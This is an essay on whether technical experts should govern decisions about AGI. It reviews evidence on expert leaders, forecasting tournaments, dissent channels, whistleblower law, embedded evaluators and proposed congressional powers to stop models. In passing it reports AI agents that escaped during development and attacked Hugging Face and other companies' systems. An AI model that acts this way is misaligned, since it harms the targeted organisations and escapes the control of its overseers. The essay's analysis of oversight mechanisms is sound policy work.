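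All of this could apply to an AI lab. When Yann LeCun complained that Alexandr Wang didn't know what attracts or repels a researcher, he was making Goodall's argument about working conditions. She also notes that people who have succeeded brilliantly in one field may become overconfident about others, a weakness that matters for AI.

### Hospitals, universities and Formula One

Goodall and her colleagues have tested the theory mostly in fields where success is fairly easy to measure.

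| Setting | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US hospitals | Heads of the top 100 hospitals in each of three specialties, 2009 | Hospitals with physicians in charge scored 8 to 9 points higher out of 100 |
| Research universities | 157 presidents of 55 universities, nine years | The president's citations explained 16% of the variation in later performance |
| University departments | Heads of department at 58 US institutions, 15 years | The head's citations explained about 7.5% of the variation in later productivity |
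| US professional basketball | 68 coaches, 1996 to 2003 | Coaches who had been outstanding players won more |
| Formula One | 141 team heads, 1950 to 2011 | Teams under former drivers finished in the top three most often |

The best-known study, *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011), compares hospitals run by physicians with hospitals run by managers, using the quality scores that U.S. News & World Report publishes for cancer, digestive disorders and heart care. Cancer hospitals run by physicians averaged 31.6 points, and those run by managers averaged 23.6. Goodall has since described the overall advantage as about 25 per cent, but the percentage depends on the comparison. In cancer care, the physicians' hospitals scored 34 per cent above the managers' hospitals but only 13 per cent above the average of all 100.

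Cancer scores also varied far more among the hospitals run by physicians, with a standard deviation of 16.3 points compared with 4.2 for those run by managers, so a few exceptional hospitals probably raised the physicians' average a good deal. Goodall checked for this by leaving out every hospital that appeared in more than one of the three rankings, and the physicians' hospitals still ranked higher. Part of the score also comes from a survey of physicians, who may think well of a hospital that a respected colleague runs, and this problem is harder to remove.

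*Physician-leaders and hospital performance revisited* (Kaiser, Schmid and Schlüchtermann, 2020), a later study of 370 German hospitals, found more mixed results. Hospitals run by physicians had fewer deaths from pneumonia and more satisfied patients, but hospitals run by people with degrees in economics or business had better results in hip and knee surgery, and probably better finances. If a leader's medical knowledge improved care in general, it is hard to see why it would help with pneumonia but not with hip and knee surgery.

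Goodall (2009), in *Highly cited leaders and the performance of research universities*, found that research quality tended to rise some years after a university appointed an accomplished scholar as president. The 16 per cent in the table is a share of the variation between universities, and does not mean that a scholar makes a university 16 per cent better. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 (0.4² = 0.16), which is substantial, but most of the variation has other causes.

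The largest data set comes from Formula One. *Expert Leaders in a Fast-Moving Environment* (Goodall and Pogrebna, 2014) examined 17,725 car entries by 106 teams and grouped the team heads by their earlier careers. Cars finished in the top three in 17 per cent of entries under former drivers, 16 per cent under former mechanics, 12 per cent under managers from other industries and 8 per cent under engineers with degrees.

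Once the researchers controlled for the team, the track, the year and the number of cars, only the former drivers still did clearly better than the managers. Among former drivers, those who had raced longer did better as team heads. Team heads with ten years of racing experience had a 16 percentage point higher chance of a top-three finish than those with none, a very large difference given that the average chance was 14 per cent.

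Goodall and Pogrebna explain why graduate engineers did worst in such a technical sport by defining a team's core business as winning races, which drivers have done and engineers haven't. That definition is reasonable for Formula One, but the theory depends heavily on identifying the core business correctly. At a frontier lab, it might be training more capable models, selling products or making AI safe, and the expert leader would be a different person in each case. A safety researcher might be in the position of the Formula One engineers, who knew a great deal about something other than the core business. Goodall expects knowledge of the core work to matter less where an organisation has several kinds of output.

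The Danish evidence covers ordinary companies, so it could support a much more general claim. According to City, University of London, Goodall and her collaborators matched 30 years of data on the profits of all Danish companies to the careers of their chief executives. Returns on assets were highest under people with decades of experience in the same industry, rather than under accountants or generalists from elsewhere. In *Credible*, Goodall describes her Danish data as covering every boss in every company over 18 years. The size of the sample is not much help, because the university doesn't report how large the advantage was or how the researchers dealt with the possibility that thriving companies promote from within their industry while failing ones look outside it.

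### Whether expert leaders caused the success

An excellent hospital may attract a distinguished physician to run it, rather than becoming excellent under one. Goodall raises this possibility herself, and her figures give it some support. Physicians held 122 of the 300 posts in her sample, or 41 per cent, but ran only about 4 per cent of all US hospitals, so elite hospitals evidently choose their heads differently from ordinary ones. She replies that the best hospitals can choose from the most candidates, so their preference for physicians is itself informative. But rich and famous institutions can have customs that do nothing for their performance.

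City, University of London reports that South Australia nevertheless cited the hospital study when it returned psychiatrists to executive posts in its mental health service, following a coroner's inquest into a girl's suicide. The decision may have been good for other reasons, but Goodall had written that her study did not establish that physicians make better leaders.

Her university study deals better with reverse causation, because the improvement came after the appointment. But it can't rule out a common cause. A university that decides to put research first may hire a famous scholar as president and also spend more on laboratories, and the laboratories alone might have raised its performance. The Formula One study compares different heads of the same team, which removes the effect of lasting advantages such as Ferrari's money and reputation. However, a team might hire a former driver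 the same year a rich sponsor arrives, and the researchers could find budgets for only two seasons.

Better studies use changes of leadership that are unrelated to how the organisation is doing. *Do CEOs Matter?* uses illness, and finds that when the heads of Danish firms spent ten days in hospital, operating profitability fell by 5.8 per cent of its average level. Since people seldom fall ill because of their company's prospects, this is good evidence that chief executives affect profits, though it doesn't show which kind of chief executive is best.

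Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, come closer to that question. They studied what happened at US and Danish firms when someone with a business degree took over from someone without one. To reduce the effect of selection, they looked separately at successions that followed retirements and, in Denmark, deaths, since a firm's troubles don't determine when its head dies.

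They also used the make-up of American boards. When a chief executive retired, boards with more MBA holders were more likely to appoint a business graduate. If those boards affected wages only through that appointment, comparing them with other boards isolates the effect of the new chief executive. This assumption isn't certain, because directors with MBAs might push for lower wages whoever runs the firm. But wages at those firms had not followed a different trend before the retirement.

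Within five years of a business graduate taking over, workers' earnings were 6 per cent lower in the US and 3 per cent lower in Denmark than they would otherwise have been. Returns on assets rose by about one and a half percentage points in both countries, but output, investment and productivity did not rise. The business graduates seem to have made firms more profitable mainly by sharing less of the profit with workers.

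The business graduates didn't make their firms produce more, which supports Goodall's doubts about general managers but only indirectly supports her theory. A chief executive without a business degree may have no special skill in the core work, and one with a business degree may have spent 30 years in the industry. *Experience Matters?* (Hamori and Koyuncu, 2015) found that heads of large US companies who had already been chief executives elsewhere did worse than those who hadn't, and that those whose earlier job was in the same or a related industry were among the weakest. If Goodall is right, skill at the work itself must help in a way that having run a similar company does not.

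Together, these studies make it likely that knowing the core work helps a leader do well. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, and the most quoted figures come from the study designs least able to establish it.

### Success for the organisation and safety for everyone else

Each of these studies measures how well an organisation achieved its own goals. Sometimes those goals match the interests of the people the organisation affects, as when a hospital tries to keep pneumonia patients alive. But Acemoglu and colleagues found that a change of leader could help shareholders and hurt workers, so a researcher who looked only at profits would have judged the business graduates successful.

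The gap could be much wider at a frontier lab. A lab succeeds by its own standards if it trains the best model and earns a good return, but most of the people an accident would harm own no shares in it and have never signed a contract with it. Nobody has tested whether expert leaders protect these people better, and the Challenger disaster suggests that they may not. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the case against launching the space shuttle and then voted to launch a few hours later.

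Some of the mechanisms in Goodall's theory might make a lab less safe. She predicts that expert leaders will use fewer surveillance measures and less rigid procedures, take more risks with technology and spend more on research. These choices help scientists do inventive work, but a lab whose AI agents have broken into other companies' systems may need stricter procedures, and a head who loves the research may find it especially hard to stop. However, an expert may also notice a danger that a salesman would miss, and a leader who plans decades ahead has more reason to care about a slow-growing risk. We can't tell from the studies which effect would be larger.

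### How well specialists predict

Decisions about AGI rest on predictions about what future systems will do, so it matters whether specialists predict well. In the best-known study of expert predictions, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

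Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own subject than well-informed people from other fields. Experts who combined many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, and the experts journalists consulted most tended to do worse. If the same is true of AI, officials should not rely most on the researchers they know from television.

AI engineers can learn from their wrong predictions more easily than Tetlock's commentators can. An engineer who predicts how next year's models will score on a test finds out within a year whether the prediction was right, while a commentator who predicts the collapse of a government can usually claim that only the timing was wrong. But engineers get no such correction on whether AI will one day kill everyone, so skill at short-term predictions may not carry over to that question.

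In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It compared 80 specialists on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers with 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made predictions alone and then in teams, and for several months tried to change one another's minds, with prizes for accuracy and for good arguments.

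The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of argument hardly brought the two groups closer, although both were intelligent and were paid to take the other side seriously. The AI specialists may not represent their field, since people who already worry about extinction are more likely to join a forecasting tournament about it, and many of the specialists had links to effective altruism, a movement that takes these risks unusually seriously. The superforecasters had made their reputations on questions that resolved within months or a few years, so their record is weak evidence of their skill at predicting 2100.

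The disagreement matters less for some decisions than for others. With a world population of eight billion, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths and a 3 per cent chance to 240 million. Either figure would justify spending a great deal on safety. But someone weighing a long halt to AI development against the diseases AI might cure could reasonably reach opposite conclusions from the two estimates.

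By 2025 the institute could check the tournament's short-term forecasts. Across all subjects, it found no significant difference in accuracy between specialists and superforecasters. Both groups had greatly underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. On four tests of AI's abilities, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. One of these results was an AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and specialists at 8.6 per cent.

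That single result should move a neutral observer some way towards the specialists. Suppose an official had thought the two groups equally likely to be the better judge of how fast AI is advancing. The specialists had given the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the generalists had, so the official should now put the chance that the specialists are the better judge at 79 per cent (8.6/(8.6 + 2.3)). When the two groups disagree about how soon a capability will arrive, the official therefore has some reason to side with the specialists, and to expect it sooner than either group does.

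The check doesn't give the same support to the specialists' estimates of extinction risk. The institute found no clear link between how accurate people had been in the short term and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Some who had expected rapid progress thought it would turn out well. So someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and still overestimate or underestimate how dangerous it will be.

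### When experts leave their own field

Even a specialist with a good record may be asked about something the record doesn't cover. In his 2019 article "Epistemic Trespassing", the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term for people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence or the skills. He gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then insisted, against the medical evidence, that large doses of vitamin C could treat serious diseases. Trespassers find it hard to notice their mistakes because they lack the knowledge to recognise them. Success in their own field also gives them an audience and the hubris that Goodall warns of.

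Ballantyne thinks it is sometimes acceptable for people to cross into another field, since many important questions need evidence from several fields and nobody is an expert in all of them. He recommends that people who do this hold their views less firmly and work with experts in the other field. Almost all questions about AGI are of this kind. Whether to delay a model's release for six months depends on how the model might fail, how fast competitors would catch up, what China's government would do and how much people would lose by waiting. A machine learning researcher is an expert on the first of those and perhaps partly on the second.

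One real example is the task force that Mittelsteadt criticised, which Congress created in 2020 to plan a national AI research resource, a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers outside the big companies. The Biden administration gave the task force's 12 technical experts some help from an economist and a policy specialist, but their report had only two paragraphs on the economic question of whether the cost of computing really kept people out of AI research. Mittelsteadt thought most of the report was what engineers do best, a detailed design for a product.

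Mittelsteadt adds that market research had found that computing costs weren't a major obstacle in most cases. That may have been true of most AI projects in 2023, but it isn't true of training a frontier model, which now takes agreements worth many billions of dollars. The task force may therefore have been partly right to assume that computing costs were an obstacle, but it should still have looked for evidence before recommending a remedy. Congress is also partly to blame, because it asked how to create the resource, and the task force answered that question. Mittelsteadt doesn't think that the resource is necessarily a bad idea or that the task force failed.

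He concludes that governments need technologists alongside economists, lawyers and others, and that Congress shouldn't require technical people to lead. This is more modest than it sounds, because it would still put a computer scientist in charge of finding out whether a model can help someone attack a power station, and an economist in charge of working out who would pay for the delay.

### Experts' own interests

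The task force had another problem, which adding more economists might not have fixed. AI researchers would be the main users of a free national supply of computing power, so people from that field had a reason to recommend one. This could have swayed them even if they were honest, because people find it easier to believe an argument when they would benefit from its being true.

The interests are much larger at the labs, where many researchers own shares that could lose value if there were a long delay. Academics may depend on a lab for funding, access to models or their next job. Critics of the labs have interests too. An organisation that raises money to prevent a catastrophe would struggle if its donors decided the catastrophe was unlikely, and an author who has predicted disaster has a reputation to protect.

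These interests push experts in different directions, but they don't cancel out, because the labs have far more money than their critics. A government that wanted experts to decide could first require them to sell their shares in the labs, as the chair of the UK's AI Security Institute did with his stake in Anthropic. Selling would remove the direct financial interest but leave friendships, hopes of future employment and years of belief in the work. The requirement may also put off the people with the most recent knowledge, who would have the most to sell.

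Experts deserve more trust when their estimates go against their interests. Evan Hubinger, who works for Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction from AI above ten per cent. His interest in Anthropic's success gives him no obvious reason to exaggerate that risk, unless one accepts the theory that labs frighten people to sell products. But that interest may still influence his view of what to do about the risk, such as whether a careful lab should keep building AI.

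### Why knowing better doesn't make someone the boss

Suppose some group of experts would make better decisions about AGI than anyone else. On the philosopher David Estlund's view, this would not entitle them to make those decisions. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising the better ones. But he rejects the inference that those people should rule, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy.

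A surgeon may know far better than a patient whether an operation is wise, and that is a reason for the patient to listen. But the surgeon's right to operate comes from the patient's consent, so the surgeon may not operate if the patient refuses.

A whole society can't give consent in that way, since people will never all agree. Estlund's test is whether a system of authority could be justified to every reasonable point of view, and he thinks rule by experts fails it because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. AI is an unusually clear case, because Hubinger and LeCun both know how language models work, yet Hubinger fears that AI will kill everyone and LeCun thinks language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence. A country that handed the decision to "the experts" would first have to choose between people like them, and that choice would largely determine the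 decision. NASA's administrator had the same difficulty on a smaller scale when former astronauts with doctorates disagreed about the Artemis II heat shield.

Estlund's second objection applies even if everyone could agree on a test of knowledge. The people who passed it might share biases that nobody has identified, and those biases could do more harm than their knowledge does good. People who choose careers in AI tend to find it exciting, frightening or both. They are also richer than most of those who would lose their jobs to it.

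### Replies to the democratic objection

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right not to be subjected to incompetent decisions when the stakes are high. If jurors convicted a man of murder without listening to the evidence, they would wrong him, even if the court had chosen them fairly. In the same way, a minister who let a lab release a dangerous model without understanding the tests would wrong the people it harmed.

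Brennan's argument is persuasive as a complaint against careless decision-makers, but less so as a case for any particular replacement. When a jury is negligent, a court orders a new trial with another jury rather than letting the best-informed person present give the verdict. A minister can also become competent enough by taking advice, provided that someone makes sure the advice reaches them.

The people who now make most of the decisions about AGI have no public mandate either. Lazar and Pascal call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for a few companies to pursue AGI on their own, and argue that a company's board can't represent the societies whose future it would change. Estlund's question applies to Sam Altman or Mark Zuckerberg at least as much as to a committee of scientists. Experts would have no less legitimacy than these executives, and they might know more.

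A defender of the labs could reply that owners have a right to run their own business. That is a good answer to employees and investors, who agreed to take part, but a much weaker one to people who face a risk they never accepted. This is why a chemical company needs a permit to build a plant beside a town, even on land it owns.

The reply about mandates doesn't work against elected governments. The US officials who forced Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 may have misunderstood how dangerous the model was, but they acted for an elected president. If technical experts had overruled them, the decision might have been better but would have been less legitimate. So the case for letting experts overrule the heads of labs is stronger than the case for letting them overrule governments.

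Legislatures can avoid some of this conflict by delegating authority to experts, as they do with central banks and drug regulators. According to Mittelsteadt, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a computer science degree, argued for an AI agency in 2023 on the grounds that legislators lack the knowledge to write the rules themselves. Estlund's objection has little force against such an agency, because its officials would get their authority from a law and the people's representatives could remove them.

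Delegating decisions to experts works best for questions of fact. An agency of specialists can find out whether a model gives a novice working instructions for making anthrax, but it has no special ability to judge how large a risk of mass death is worth accepting for faster medical research, because that depends on what people value. Oppenheimer and the other scientists on the 1945 panel acknowledged this limit when they wrote that they had no special competence in political and military problems, though they still advised using the bomb.

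In practice the two kinds of question are hard to keep apart. An agency that decides a model is "safe enough" at a one in 10,000 risk, but not at one in 1,000, has chosen how much danger the public will bear, though outsiders may see the choice as a technical detail. Lazar and Pascal welcome labs' efforts to invite public comment on how models should behave, but they argue that whoever decides which questions the public may answer keeps the real control. A legislature that chooses among options drawn up by specialists is in much the same position as the public, unless it can ask for other options.

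For that reason, Lazar and Pascal want democracies to decide first whether to build AGI at all, not only which safety rules should apply to it. They point to human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. The comparison is imperfect because cloning offered little profit or military advantage, while governments and investors see both in AGI. Voters might also approve AGI while knowing less about the danger than specialists do. Supporters of democracy have to accept that possibility, but they can still insist that specialists get a full hearing before the vote.

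Lazar and Pascal also think an AGI would probably be better than most people at designing and enforcing rules. Societies might therefore hand it one task of government after another until it was setting their priorities as well, which they think would end democracy. This should worry researchers who claim authority because they know more, since they would have no principled reason to deny the same authority to a machine that knew more than they did.

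## Rules that give technical dissenters a binding say

Estlund's objection to experts ruling other people is much weaker against an engineer who can only make a manager answer a complaint or wait two weeks before acting. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this kind of power to that of the tribunes in ancient Rome, who could block officials' actions but could not govern in their place. Governments and companies have tried many versions of it, and the weakest guarantee only that someone senior will read the complaint.

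### A guaranteed reader

The US State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971. Diplomats who disagree with a policy can send a message through the channel, which the department's policy planning staff pass to the secretary of state and other senior officials. The staff must send a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid punishing the sender.

None of the best-known dissents clearly changed a policy. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, forwarded a telegram in which 20 American officials condemned their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon went on supporting Pakistan, and Blood lost his post. In 2016, 51 diplomats used the State Department's dissent channel to call for military strikes on the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them. In 2017, about 1,000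 people signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, and his spokesman said they could "get with the program" or go.

A message from the embassy in Kabul came closer to succeeding. On 13 July 2021, 23 staff warned that the Afghan government might soon collapse and asked for a faster evacuation. The next day, the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with Americans. But an airlift takes more than a day to plan, so the decision was probably well advanced before the message arrived.

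Famous dissents may make dissent look less effective than it is, because people leak the ones that fail, while successful ones may stay classified. Warnings often never reach the person they are meant for, and the channel does solve that problem. Through it, Rodney Rocha's request for pictures of Columbia and Leo Szilard's petition to Truman would both have arrived.

### A reasoned answer

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, an employee who disagrees with an agency position and can't settle the matter informally can file a "differing professional opinion". A manager must appoint a small panel of people who had no part in the original decision, and the employee can propose names for one of the seats. The panel investigates and reports to a senior manager, who decides and explains the decision in writing. The employee can appeal to the agency's top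 staff official or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it met its licence conditions for earthquakes on newly studied faults. The panel disagreed, as did the official who heard his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running. But Peck did get a technical response to his argument, which Thiokol's engineers never got on the night before the Challenger launch.

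Joram Hopenfeld, another NRC engineer, got a better result but waited much longer. In 1991 he began to object to how much cracking the agency tolerated in steam generator tubes, which carry hot radioactive water. An advisory committee reviewed his case about nine years later and thought several of his concerns deserved more work. The NRC added them to its research plans but kept its rules. A frontier lab may release several generations of models in a year, so a lab that copied this procedure would need deadlines measured in days.

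The NRC publishes many of its case files, but apparently not a success rate. Such a rate would be hard to interpret because managers who expect to lose before a panel may concede earlier.

### Protection from retaliation

A right to complain does little for people who expect to lose their jobs for using it. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected lab employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish these employees for reporting a concern, or use a contract to keep them silent, if they reasonably believe that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or that it has broken the Act. The largest labs must also run an anonymous reporting system, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and show the reports to their directors every quarter.

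An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The lab then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee considerably, since labs rarely explain dismissals in public.

The law has two large gaps, however. First, a researcher who trains models and has no responsibility for risk, as Jacob Coxon was, probably falls outside the definition. Second, the law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but it does not list journalists or outside evaluators. OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it dismissed in October was partly about conversations with METR, so SB 53 might not help them even if their account is right. KJZZ reported that one of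 the three, Jasmine Wang, told her former colleagues that they could also be dismissed without being told why.

Other proposals would cover more people. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Jay Obernolte sponsored in the House, would protect contractors as well as employees and bar companies from making them waive that protection. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a package of more than 20 earlier AI proposals in April 2026, including support for whistleblowers. Congress has passed neither. Tam's *United States* describes a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reports and whistleblowers. A Utah bill would have let AI whistleblowers sue, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*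 (2026).

Legal protection often disappoints the people who rely on it. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of decisions under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report corporate fraud. Only 3.6 per cent won at the first stage and 6.5 per cent on appeal, though those figures leave out settlements and some of the claims were surely weak. Nobody knows yet how lab staff will fare under California's SB 53, because the state's attorney general publishes the first count of reports in 2027. Even if whistleblowers win, the law only remedies the punishment and doesn't give them a say over the release.

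### A seat on the board

German law gives employees a vote on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees a company's managers. In most companies with more than 500 employees, workers elect a third of the board's members. Above 2,000 employees, they elect half, but the chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties.

The best evidence on what these seats change comes from a German reform in August 1994. Before then, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of their board seats. The reform ended this requirement for small companies founded afterwards but kept it for existing ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared otherwise similar companies founded shortly before and shortly after the change. Worker directors had no measurable effect on wages, even in companies that were free to set their own pay. They did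 not reduce investment and may have increased it.

This finding removes one common objection, that workers on the board will drain a company of money. But workers presumably care a great deal about pay, and if holding a third of the seats did not change their pay, holding a third of the seats at an AI lab might not let them stop many releases. The study did not examine safety or individual votes. Directors also can't vote on something that nobody mentions to them. Volkswagen is a discouraging example, since workers' representatives held half of its board seats while the company was cheating on emissions tests.

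A framework from Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, would put a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate on the board of every AI company. Each company would also have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Reserving a seat for a safety specialist seems more promising than letting staff elect a director. The 95 per cent of OpenAI's staff who demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023 would have been very unlikely to elect a director who wanted to slow him down.

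### A cord that stops the line

A worker at a Toyota plant who notices a fault can pull a cord beside the assembly line. A team leader comes to help, and if the two can't fix the fault before the car reaches a marked point, the line stops. Nobody may punish the worker for pulling the cord. NASA's technical authorities can also hold up a project, but unlike the Toyota worker, they may have to argue their case, because the project's manager can appeal to the administrator.

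Kazuhiro Mishina reported in *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (1992), a Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant, that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift on average, and that one of those pulls typically stopped the line. None of the other arrangements has changed decisions nearly as often.

Toyota can let workers pull a cord to flag a fault because each pull usually takes a minute or less of a team leader's time, and the worker and the leader can both look at the fault. Pausing an AI release is far more disruptive, and the engineer who asks for the pause may have only a worrying test result to point to.

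### Three questions for the labs

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a first step that is much easier than a cord. They want every lab to answer three questions in public. Who inside the lab can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes? Who outside the lab checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A good answer needs a person's name, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stopping mechanism that somebody has used or tested. A lab that has never stopped anything would have to admit it. For the third question, the lab would publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and would say in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

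The main tool is a written record of every important decision, made before anyone acts on the decision. It includes who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether the decision could still be reversed, and what happened afterwards. The public would see a summary that names the person who decided. Only an independent supervisor would see the names of those who objected, so that a junior engineer could object without becoming known for it.

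The proposal's main attraction is that a lab could start all of this next week without slowing down or getting a rival's consent. However, there is little evidence that it would work. The paper lists fifty older safeguards, from football referees to quarantine, and says that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted. But the list includes only safeguards that people still remember, so it leaves out single rules that led to nothing. One of its examples is the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood until Pope John Paul II weakened the office in 1983. John Paul II then canonised saints at a record rate. This may have happened because nobody could say no, or he may have weakened the office because he already wanted more saints. Three of the paper's four writers disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

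Staff may also treat the record as paperwork. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) asked the developers at an AI start-up with about ten technical staff how they saw the requirements of the EU's AI law. The developers took rules seriously when these helped users or their own work, but saw those meant for verification as box-ticking. A decision record is also meant for verification, though the study covered only one very small company.

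### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic, including desks, badges and company laptops, New Jersey 101.5 reported in *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. The evaluation group Apollo Research explained the need for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had usually tested only the finished model shortly before release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught them.

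Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state where the removals mattered.

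METR also used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider publicly contradicting a lab about the lab's own safety threshold is progress. But METR could not make Anthropic act on this, and by then the models were almost four months old.

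OpenAI has delivered less than it promised. Under OpenAI's November agreements, a six-person Apollo team is working inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls well short of employee-level access. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the September accord with President Trump. The White House has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

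No embedded evaluator is publicly known to have changed a release yet. Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible AI work at Meta, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues would add two of those tools: money that doesn't come directly from the lab, and the authority to halt a short list of actions. The list would cover starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model and letting agents operate outside a sealed environment.

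### Stopping powers before Congress

Several proposals in Washington would create a legal power to stop a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most comprehensive, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* describes a narrower proposal. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress.

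| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (House draft) | The commerce secretary | Emergency orders available almost at once, but most other measures only after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act (Senate) | The government, by refusing approval for release | Private organisations do the testing |
| FRONTIER Act (House, revised) | The Commerce Department | No binding federal safety standards |
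| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | The Department of Homeland Security | Only systems offered to outsiders, and only incidents outside structured tests |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Only a near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three they compare. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the US testing centre limit how fast a lab's models improve. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though only one sponsor, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican. Its sponsors promise civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But even if Congress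 passed it in January 2027, most of it would not apply until mid-2028.

What a bill covers depends on its exact wording. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it, because that attack began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the Commerce Department suspend a model even inside the company that built it, according to *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*.

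Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could then act only through a court, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. That would protect labs from a repeat of June, when officials forced Fable 5 off the market by letter. But Baker Botts notes that no incident has come near the draft's threshold, so the government might have to wait for an incident far worse than the Hugging Face attack before going to court.

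All these proposals leave the final decision with officials or judges. An engineer who wants to stop a release would still have to persuade one of them, and evaluators would mostly supply the evidence. This fits the democratic objection to rule by experts, but it also means a commerce secretary could ignore technical advice under any of these laws.

The prospects for such rules are uncertain. President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). California may act sooner. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* explains that the state's outgoing governor has recommended emergency shutdown orders and continuing oversight by independent evaluators, and that the legislature returns on 7 December.

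### One release under two rules

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether a dissenter can stop a release or only record an objection. A lab plans to release a model on Monday. The Thursday before, an engineer finds a way past one of its safeguards and asks for two more weeks of testing. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that criminals could use the flaw to do $10 billion of damage, and that the tests would allow the lab to fix it. The delay would cost the lab $100 million. If the damage happened, the lab would expect to lose a tenth of that amount through lawsuits and lost customers.

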